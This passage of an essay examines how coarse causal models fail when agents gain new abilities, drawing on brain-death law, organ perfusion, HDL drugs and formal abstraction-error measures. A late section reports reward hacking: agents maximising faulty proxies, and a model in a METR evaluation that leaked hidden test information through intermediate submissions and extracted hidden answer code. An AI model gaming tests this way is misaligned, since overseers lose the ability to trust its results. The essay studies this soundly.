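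The commission supported the Uniform Determination of Death Act, a model law for states to adopt. Under the act, a person is dead after the irreversible loss of either circulation and breathing or all functions of the entire brain. It is now the law in 37 states, and every US jurisdiction recognises some form of brain-based standard. But Clinton argues that its drafters avoided explaining how the two standards relate because they wanted wide agreement. The neurologist James Bernat and two colleagues proposed an alternative, which stated that all death is brain death and that a stopped heart is only evidence of it. The commission thought this an unnecessary break with tradition.

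### Alan Shewmon's objections

Loss of the whole brain is a second way to detect the same death only if it really does mean the end of the living body. The standard argument was that the brain integrates the body's parts into a single organism. *Death, unity, and the brain* quotes one version, in which the brain coordinates temperature, fluids, nutrition, breathing and circulation, so that a patient without it is just a collection of separate subsystems. According to *The intractable problems with brain death and possible solutions*, Julius Korein, a medical adviser to the commission, claimed in 1978 that the heart would stop irreversibly whatever doctors did, usually within 48 hours of brain death.

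Alan Shewmon argued that many patients who meet the brain-based standard of death are still living organisms. He tried to state precisely the idea of integration that the standard's defenders use. *Death as the Cessation of an Organism and the Moral Status Alternative* reports that he requires an organism to have at least one property that arises from the interaction of its parts and belongs only to the whole. This isn't sufficient, since a society could have such a property too. His other criterion is that a body that needs less technical help than a similar body that is clearly alive must be at least as well integrated.

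This is a problem for the standard argument, because some living patients in intensive care need more help than some patients with brain death. If a conscious patient who needs a ventilator, plus machines and drugs to support several other organs, counts as alive, then so would a body that needs only a ventilator and basic care. *How many ways can you die?* credits Shewmon with being the first to make the vague notion of an integrated organism testable for this purpose.

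How long such bodies survive also matters. *The ethics of donation and transplantation* responds to a claim that intensive care can sustain a brain-dead patient indefinitely. If it can, and death means losing the unity of the organism, then the defenders' reason for calling the patient dead fails. A ventilator only moves air and doesn't heal wounds or regulate fluids, which counts against the possible reply that the machines are doing the integrating.

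In 2009, the President's Council took the evidence of continuing bodily integration seriously, but most of its members still found the whole-brain standard sound and counted these patients as dead. According to *A survey of American neurologists about brain death*, the council gave a new reason for this verdict: an organism is dead when it no longer interacts with its surroundings to get what it needs to survive.

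This counts against the claim that only the test had changed. If the concept had stayed the same, evidence that the test didn't match it should have led people to abandon the test. Instead, some defenders revised the concept to fit the test. They may still have been right about the patients, since people often recognise a case correctly before they can explain why. But their later explanation can't show that the old value was kept, because it differs from the one that first justified the change.

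### Restarting the circulation of organ donors

Another new ability has affected the other half of the definition. Some donors die after doctors withdraw life support and their circulation stops. After a waiting period, doctors declare them dead. In normothermic regional perfusion, surgeons then block the arteries to the brain and use a pump to restart the flow of warm blood through the rest of the body, which keeps organs in better condition. When the restored flow includes the chest, the heart can start beating again inside the donor, and surgeons can check how well it works before they remove it, as *Contemporary strategies for donor heart preservation in heart transplantation* describes.

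In 2021, the American College of Physicians objected that donors are declared dead on the grounds that their loss of circulation is irreversible, which is "apparently inaccurate since circulation is restored". Deseret News' *Innovative organ recovery practice is at the heart of medical ethics debate* (2024) quotes this statement. The college accepted that the donor is dead by the time surgeons remove the organs, but only because the surgeons have kept blood from the brain. It described the procedure as retrieval after "the induction of brain death". If that description is right, the procedure conflicts with the dead donor rule, which says that donors must be dead before surgeons take their organs and must not die because of the procurement.

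One reply replaces "irreversible" with "permanent". According to *Barriers and solutions for introducing donation after circulatory death (DCD) in Japan*, European transplant specialists use "permanent" to mean that circulation will not return by itself and that nobody has tried to restart it. Turan (2025), in *Thoracoabdominal normothermic regional perfusion*, examines this distinction among others and concludes that the procedure is permissible and even required wherever it is affordable and technically possible.

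Changing the word doesn't obviously help, because in this procedure someone does restart the circulation. A defender of the change has to add that the circulation that matters is to the brain. That view is reasonable and close to Bernat's, but the act lists circulation and brain function as separate standards.

The dispute also shows a weakness in the argument that utility stays defined. Whether a loss is "irreversible" depends on the available interventions as well as the state of the body. If two people's hearts have stopped in exactly the same way, but only one of them is near a hospital that could reverse the loss, it may be irreversible only for the other. So when doctors gain an ability, the coarse variable "dead" can change its value for the same bodily state. Tau is then no longer a fixed function of the body, and we can't assume that the old goal simply applies to the new states.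 Clinton notes that better resuscitation has made irreversibility a problem for the law, but the connection with tau is an inference.

Officials have so far concentrated on keeping blood from the brain. In *Ensuring Safety and Reliability in Normothermic Regional Perfusion Protocols* (2025), the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which runs the US transplant system, confirmed reports that blood had accidentally reached donors' brains, but called such events extremely rare. OPTN's *Update on Normothermic Regional Perfusion* later advised surgeons to cut the arteries to the head as well as closing them, so that any blood that gets through drains away. It also advised against drugs that paralyse donors and could hide signs of life, and said that any donor who shows such signs must go back to their original medical team.

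It isn't always clear what counts as a sign of life. The minutes of a June 2026 meeting, OPTN's *Normothermic Regional Perfusion (NRP) Workgroup* (2026), record a debate about whether diaphragm movements show that blood has reached the brain or could be spinal cord reflexes. The members thought the research didn't fully settle the question.

On 6 November 2026 the network's board approved the first national policy on the procedure, to take effect on 6 December. In NPR's *An organ transplant controversy tests 'the dead donor rule'* (2026), the bioethicist Lainie Friedman Ross says the procedure takes organs from people who are "no longer dead". Raymond Lynch, who directs transplantation at the federal agency that oversees the network, replies that it is ethical and, if surgeons do it properly, safe. Another bioethicist, Matthew DeCamp, thinks the policy came before anyone had resolved the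 basic questions. European specialists took a position similar to Lynch's in *The bucharest international (ESOT) consensus on controlled donation* (2026), which accepts the procedure under the dead donor rule if surgeons reliably keep blood from the brain but notes important legal differences between countries.

In OPTN's *Response to Questions from the Community*, the part headed with the definition of death discusses only how to keep blood from reaching the brain and what to do if it does. In practice, the safeguards address blood flow to the brain, while the law still treats the loss of circulation as a separate way of being dead. An attempt to revise the act began in 2020, but the drafters paused it indefinitely in 2023 because they couldn't agree.

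### Evidence that would decide the question

If a failed abstraction damages only the plans, a correct fine-grained model should solve the problem. It very likely would for HDL, because people who want to avoid heart attacks would have little left to argue about once they knew exactly what each way of raising HDL does to the heart. But much of the disagreement about death would remain. Two doctors can agree about the condition of every organ in a patient on a ventilator, and about what will happen to each organ, and still disagree about whether the patient is alive.

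But a disagreement between two people doesn't show that either one's goal has been damaged. One may always have cared about the person's mind and the other about the living body. While mind and body failed together, both people could use the same word and support the same laws. The ventilator then exposed the difference. On this reading, nobody's values changed, and the failure damaged only a rule shared by people with different values.

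This is probably true for some people. It is less plausible for people who had never thought about the difference and formed an opinion only when a hospital or legislature needed one. The institutions are the clearest example. The Harvard committee openly gave organ supply as one reason for new criteria, and the act's drafters chose wording that people with incompatible views could accept. These institutions seem to have chosen a new rule, even if many people living under it kept their old values.

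The best evidence would come from asking the same people before and after they gain an ability. Researchers could describe a future procedure in enough detail to settle the facts, and record what people would want and why. If most give the same answer and the same reason once the procedure exists, their goal stayed the same and only their plans had to change. If they couldn't answer at first, or their later answers follow whatever hospitals find convenient, the old goal didn't cover the case and they have added to it. Researchers can still do this for treatments in the laboratory, though it is too late for the ventilator.

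## Can the failure be foreseen before the new action is used?

On the indexed view, an agent should recheck its coarse model whenever it gains an action. This helps only if it can do so before using the new action, which requires a description of what the action will do. Similarly, researchers can ask people about a future medical procedure only if somebody can already describe its effects.

For a new action a, the agent needs to know whether

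$$\tau\left(P_X^{\mathrm{do}(a)}\right) = P_Y^{\mathrm{do}(\omega(a))}$$

The coarse model supplies only the right side. The left side has to come from a fine model that is correct about the action, or from trying the action. An agent that has neither cannot tell that its coarse model is about to fail.

### What an agent can know in advance

How much an agent can foresee varies a great deal, even among the examples already described.

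| New ability | What the agent knows beforehand | What it can foresee |
|---|---|---|
| Unscrewing one of two bulbs | How each bulb affects the light | The exact chance of light |
| Setting the lever's two causes separately | That there are two causes whose weights add up to 4 | That the coarse law is untested for these settings |
| Separating two kinds of argon | Nothing that distinguishes the kinds | Nothing in particular |
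| Raising HDL with drugs | That people with more HDL have fewer coronary events | A benefit that mostly failed to appear |

The lever shows why experience alone may not be enough. While it is intact, the results fit the true weights of 3 and 1, but they also fit 2 and 2, or 5 and −1. More experiments of the same kind would not narrow this down. To learn the separate weights, the agent has to look inside the machine, ask someone who has, or take the lever apart.

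The HDL case is worse in one respect. Doctors had a finer model than total cholesterol, and it gave a definite prediction about the new drugs, but nothing in the model indicated that the prediction was unreliable.

An agent can do part of the check with very little knowledge, because Beckers and Halpern's rule for translating interventions doesn't use the equations of the fine model. For example, if the coarse variable is the number of bulbs shining, the agent can tell in advance that its model doesn't cover removing a bulb. But the rule doesn't detect conflicting effects or unregistered changes, so passing this part of the check is not evidence that an action is safe.

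A machine that learns its own coarse variables can have the same limitation. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built a model that predicts how an ultrasound video will change under translations and rotations. The model groups small regions of the image partly by their predicted responses to those movements. Pressing harder on the skin would be a new type of action, and the model did not use responses to it when grouping regions. Fu and colleagues say that the consistency they impose does not imply strict consistency under interventions.

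### Measuring how wrong a coarse model is

So far an abstraction has been either valid or invalid, but few coarse models that people use are exactly right. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, 2019) extends the definitions to models that are only approximately right. One example is the ideal gas law, which is inaccurate for real gases but still very useful. Another is a model of El Niño, a warming of the equatorial Pacific. The fine model records wind speeds and sea surface temperatures on a grid of locations. The coarse model has one variable for wind and one for temperature, and it predicts the temperatures only roughly.

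A simple way to measure the error is to take the worst case over the allowed interventions:

$$e(\mathcal{I}) = \max_{i \in \mathcal{I}} D\left(\tau\left(P_X^{\mathrm{do}(i)}\right), P_Y^{\mathrm{do}(\omega(i))}\right)$$

where D is some measure of the distance between two distributions. Felekis, Damoulas and Giampouras (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions*, report that Beckers and colleagues also take the maximum over interventions. Their version differs in its details. It averages over the fine model's outside influences and uses the most favourable way of matching them to the coarse model's.

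When the agent gains an action, the maximum covers one more case, so it can't fall. Choosing a new omega doesn't change this, for the same reason that it can't fix an abstraction that failed on a smaller set.

In the bulb room, S records whether at least one bulb is shining. We measure the error as the largest difference between the two models' probabilities for any event. While people can only take down the whole fitting, the error is 0. With a ladder they can also remove one bulb, and we have to choose the counterpart of that action that gives the smallest error. Treating the removal as do(S = 0) or do(S = 1) gives an error of 1/2, and treating it as doing nothing gives 1/4. The ladder therefore raises the worst-case error from 0 to 1/4.

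If the worst-case error is small, the agent loses little by keeping its coarse model. Suppose the agent's utility depends only on the coarse state and lies between 0 and 1. If the error is at most ε, the coarse model's estimate of each action's expected utility is off by at most ε. The action that looks best is then at most 2ε worse than the best action, because its estimate may be ε too high and the best action's estimate ε too low.

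The average error doesn't give the same protection, and it can fall when the agent gains an action. The lever's coarse law is off by the difference between W1 and W2. An agent that can choose the settings (1, 1) and (2, 0) has errors of 0 and 2, for an average of 1. If it then learns the setting (1.25, 0.75), with an error of 0.5, the average drops to about 0.83, even though the law is no more accurate than before and the worst-case error is still 2.

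Measuring error by degrees also makes some failures foreseeable in part. Suppose the agent knows that the lever's two weights add up to 4 and that neither is negative, but not what they are. Call the weight on W1 a. Leaving the noise aside, the coarse law's error is

$$\left|aW_1 + (4-a)W_2 - 2(W_1 + W_2)\right| = |a-2|\,|W_1 - W_2|$$

Since a lies between 0 and 4, the error is at most twice the difference between the settings. An agent that sets them 0.1 apart can know before it touches the machine that its error will be no more than 0.2. This bound depends on knowing that neither weight is negative. If weights of 500 and −496 are possible, a difference of 0.1 could produce an error of almost 50.

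### Robustness to changed background conditions

Felekis and colleagues try to make abstractions reliable when circumstances change. They call a model's distribution over outside influences its environment. Rubenstein and colleagues' definition requires the detailed and abstract models to agree in one environment. Beckers and Halpern's stricter definitions require agreement in every environment, which would be impossible to check from data. Felekis and colleagues require a robust abstraction to hold across a chosen set of plausible environments.

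The method learns a linear abstraction map from samples. It allows for the outside influences on both models to shift by up to a fixed distance from the observed data, and chooses the map that performs best under the worst such shift. A theorem indicates how large this distance should be for the true environment to lie within it with high probability. The distance shrinks as the number of samples grows.

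The method assumes that the set of interventions and omega are both known, and it averages the error over that set. The opponent cannot choose a new intervention, so the guarantee protects against changed background conditions but not against new actions.

In an experiment closer to this question, Felekis and colleagues simulated lung cancer diagnosis and deliberately assigned some fine interventions to the wrong coarse ones. Their method had an average error of 304.1 with the best setting of the distance and 459.1 with the setting their theory recommended, against 305.5 for the same method with no protection. These interventions were mislabelled, not new, but even here the protection made almost no difference at best. It helped much more with the problem it was designed for. On images of coloured digits with heavy added noise, the error was 48.2 at the best setting and 215.0 at the recommended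 one, against 22,200.7 without protection.

Some new actions, though, have the same effect as a change in the outside influences. Closing the curtains in the bulb room amounts to making the daylight variable E3 always 0. Removing the first bulb has the same effect as making E1 always 0, because the bulb copies E1. An abstraction that holds for every distribution over these influences stays correct in both cases, as long as somebody adjusts the coarse model's own outside influences to match. The lever's effect can't be reproduced this way, because a single outside influence moves both causes and no change in its distribution can make them differ.

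This suggests that we could prepare for new actions, to a limited extent, by asking whether an unusual environment could already have produced the same result. Felekis and colleagues don't propose this. The distance they recommend allows for sampling error, so an action as drastic as permanently removing daylight could easily fall outside it.

### Testing abstractions on simulated systems

If an agent has a fine model, it can try a new action in simulation. In *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) tested how well various measures detect a bad abstraction in this setting. They built ten pairs of fine and coarse models. The fine models included a gas of interacting particles, a predator-prey population, a gene network and an early computer chip simulated down to its transistors. For each pair, they prepared a valid abstraction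 and at least one deliberately broken version.

The comparison covered more than thirty measures. Some assess only whether the two models give similar outputs in normal operation, others whether the outputs respond similarly to changed inputs, and others how much information the coarse variables carry. None of these reliably distinguished the valid abstractions from the broken ones. Measures based on intervening on both models and comparing the results did much better.

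Méloux and colleagues recommend measuring the causal abstraction error. In one version, a program picks a coarse intervention at random, then picks one of the fine interventions that correspond to it. It runs both the coarse and fine models, compares their results in coarse terms, and averages over many such runs. It also disturbs fine variables that the abstraction leaves out, to check that they are irrelevant. For most systems, about 30 sampled interventions were enough to detect a broken abstraction.

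Two of the smaller experiments resemble the problem of new actions. In one, a variable M can be 0, 1, 2 or 3, but the system's natural inputs only make it 0 or 2. In a correct coarse model, the output switches on when M is at least 2, while in a broken one it switches on when M is at least 1. The models differ only at M = 1, so nobody could tell them apart by watching the system run. The test found the error by setting M to 1 directly. An agent that learned to set M to 1 in the real system would find it too, perhaps with worse consequences.

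In the other experiment, the coarse model leaves out two variables, a and b, as irrelevant. In the broken version, the output also switches on whenever exactly one of them is on. The omission does no harm while both stay off. The versions of the measure that disturbed a and b detected the problem, and the others missed it completely.

The tests found failures in states that had never occurred, which is encouraging for an agent that can simulate its actions. But in every case the testers had an accurate fine model that contained every variable that mattered. They could disturb a and b only because both were in the simulation. Before the discovery of Whifnium, no simulation of argon that physicists wrote would have included the difference between the two kinds.

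The fine model may also be wrong about the new action. Méloux and colleagues prove that, under some assumptions about how the interventions are sampled, the total error along a chain of models is at most the sum of the errors between neighbouring models. If the coarse model has an error of 0.1 relative to the middle one, and the middle one has an error of 0.2 relative to the most detailed, the total is at most 0.3. We can treat the real system as the most detailed member of such a chain. Simulation measures the error between the coarse model and the agent's fine model, but not the error between the fine model and the world, such as the error caused by leaving the blown fuse out of the two-bulb model.

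Random sampling also tends to miss rare failures. Méloux and colleagues find that if an explanation is wrong on a fraction p of inputs, the number of samples needed to notice grows in proportion to 1/p. If a failure affects one intervention in a million, it takes about three million random samples for a 95 percent chance of hitting it at least once.

Rare failures matter more to a planner than to a scientist, because a planner doesn't choose actions at random. Suppose an agent has 1,000 possible actions and its coarse model is exactly right about 999 of them, the best of which is worth 0.9. The model predicts that the remaining action is worth 1, but it is really worth 0. The average error is only 0.001, and 30 random samples would most likely miss the bad prediction. The agent will still choose that action and lose 0.9, because planners look for high predicted values and some of the highest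 are mistakes. The worst-case error is 1, which is a far better guide to the agent's loss. But it is also much harder to estimate by sampling, and Méloux and colleagues give ease of estimation as a reason for using the average.

### Revising the abstraction after a surprise

An agent could instead accept that it will sometimes be surprised and plan to recover quickly. Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023), in *Continual Causal Abstractions*, sketch how this might work. In their example, a dietitian believes that a balanced diet lowers total cholesterol and that lower cholesterol means less heart disease. A sumo wrestler then joins the programme and eats three times as much as the plan allows. His total cholesterol rises, but his risk of heart disease falls, because the increase was in HDL. (The drug trials give reason to doubt that HDL protects the heart.)

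Their plan has four steps. The program learns a causal model from the patient records and extracts simple rules from it, such as "high total cholesterol means high risk". When a new patient contradicts a rule, the program sets aside that rule and the column of data behind it. It then searches the remaining columns for a new abstraction that fits the whole history, and in this case it should arrive at LDL and HDL.

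Zečević and colleagues present this as a direction for research and report no experiments. They say they don't know how to search for the new abstraction map efficiently. Several groups, including Felekis and colleagues, have since published methods for learning such maps, but those methods assume a fixed set of interventions.

The other shortcoming they admit, which is more serious for an agent with growing abilities, is that the plan works only if the original records already contained LDL and HDL. A dietitian who had measured only total cholesterol would learn that her rule was wrong and have nothing to replace it with. This is a good reason to record more than the current model needs. If an agent records W1 and W2 separately, even while the lever is intact and the two columns are identical, it can see which setting went with which result the first time they differ.

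Revision also starts too late for some purposes, because a prediction must fail first and someone has to bear the consequences. This is acceptable if the first failure is small and the agent notices it. If the agent measures only the average of W1 and W2, its predictions about the average still hold when Z drifts, so no revision starts.

A small deliberate trial can reduce the harm from testing a new action. With the lever in pieces, an agent could set W1 to 1.05 and W2 to 0.95. Z would then average 4.1 instead of 4, and after enough repetitions to cancel out the noise, the agent could work out that the weights are 3 and 1. Because the machine's law is linear, the agent would then also know the effect of every larger difference. But the two medicines that are harmless alone and dangerous together might be harmless together at low doses, in which case a cautious trial would be falsely reassuring.

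### Evidence from learning agents

Experiments with learning agents give some idea of how often greater ability causes trouble without an early warning. In an early example, *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Alexander Pan, Kush Bhatia and Jacob Steinhardt trained agents to maximise a proxy reward, then scored them on the true reward, meaning what the designers wanted. They used nine faulty proxies across four simulated environments: traffic control, epidemic response, blood glucose control and an Atari game.

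"The Effects of Reward Misspecification" sorts the faults in proxies into three types. A proxy can give the right considerations the wrong weights, or measure something over too small an area. It can also use a different quantity to stand for the same concept, which the paper calls an ontological fault. For example, average speed and average commuting time both seem to describe how well traffic flows. An agent that can only smooth the traffic improves both, but one that learns to keep cars from joining a motorway can raise the average speed while drivers wait on the slip road.

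*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* varied how capable the agents were in several ways, including the size of their neural networks, the length of training and how finely they could control their actions. More capable agents often earned a higher proxy reward and a lower true reward. In some cases the proxy worked well until capability passed a certain level, when the agent's behaviour changed and the true reward dropped sharply. If such sudden drops are common, good results from weaker agents, or from a weaker version of the same agent, are poor evidence of how a more capable one will behave.

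In a more recent case, METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, evaluated OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR gave the model over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, and calculated the length of task that the model completes half the time.

It was difficult to decide what counts as completing a task, and the estimate depends heavily on how METR scores attempts that involve cheating. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. It detected more cheating by this model than by any public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code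 that described the expected answer.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | None reported |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust. From other benchmark scores and the general trend, it concluded that the model was not far beyond the best existing ones. (OpenAI had the right to approve the post before publication, but METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.)

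"Task completed" combined two facts, that a submission passed the tests and that the model did the work. For a model that never cheats, these always occur together, and the three methods give the same answer. Once a model can pass without doing the work, the two facts can vary separately, much as LDL and HDL can within total cholesterol. The highest of the three estimates is then more than 20 times the lowest.

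METR had partly foreseen this, because its standard method already treated cheating as failure. To write that rule, METR needed to know only that a submission could pass without a real solution, not how a model would cheat. This suggests that an agent, or the people responsible for it, can track several measures that currently agree and treat the first disagreement as evidence that a summary is failing. This doesn't work if a model cheats and nobody notices, because all three scoring methods then count the attempt as an honest success.

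Neither study tests causal abstraction directly, because neither specifies a fine and a coarse causal model or a map between their interventions. A proxy reward can also fail for reasons unrelated to abstraction, such as badly chosen weights. METR thinks that the wording of tasks and prompts can affect how much a model cheats, so the disagreement between its figures doesn't come from new ability alone. Still, the studies show that two measures can agree for weaker agents and disagree for stronger ones, as the theory would lead us to expect.

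### Refusing untested actions

The simplest precaution is for an agent to keep a list of the actions it has checked and refuse all others. The lack of detail in its coarse model then never leads it to a worse choice, and it avoids the ambiguities in its goal that new actions can expose.

An agent that refuses new actions loses whatever they would have been worth. In the bulb room, an occupant who refuses to unscrew one bulb because her coarse model doesn't cover it gives up 0.075 in expected value each time. She also never collects the evidence that would let her add the action to the list of allowed interventions.

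Whether a trial is worthwhile depends on how bad the result could be. Suppose the new action has an even chance of being as good as she hopes, and she could use it 100 times. If it works, she gains 7.5 in total. If it fails, she loses some amount once, notices, and stops. The trial is then worth making if that loss is less than 7.5, which it almost certainly is for a bulb. For an action that could kill someone or that nobody can reverse, the loss can be so large that the trial is not worth making even when success is very likely.

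Refusing untested actions isn't always safe either. When W1 jams at 2, an agent that may only move both causes together can do nothing, and Z stays wrong. A rule that forbids untested actions works only if the old ones are still good enough, and circumstances may have changed so that none of them is.

A list of checked actions has a larger gap, because an agent can learn to combine them. Each of the two medicines passes the check alone, but taking one after the other causes illness half the time. The METR case probably worked in a similar way. Writing code and making intermediate submissions were presumably ordinary parts of the tasks, so a list of permitted tools would not have stopped the model from using them in a way the testers hadn't intended.

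Checking every combination of actions is impractical. Ten actions give ten billion sequences of ten steps, and trying one per second would take over 300 years. If a repertoire means the sequences that an agent can find, it also grows every time the agent learns something, so there is no obvious time to check it.

Cohen's condition is a better approach because actions that agree with the model from every starting state also agree with it in sequence. For the medicines, this means checking two actions in each of four states, or eight checks, without listing any sequences. But a system with only 100 two-valued variables has about 10^30 states, too many to check one at a time, so the agent needs a fine model whose structure lets it rule out many states together.

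An agent could also refuse unfamiliar states instead of unfamiliar actions. It would keep W1 and W2 equal whichever actions it used, and it would never let a patient have both medicines. This catches dangerous combinations that a list of actions misses, if the agent can predict which state a combination leads to. But the agent can avoid only the states that its variables distinguish. If it recorded only the temperature, pressure, volume and amount of Jaynes's argon, it could use the special pistons and still appear to stay within the states it had checked.
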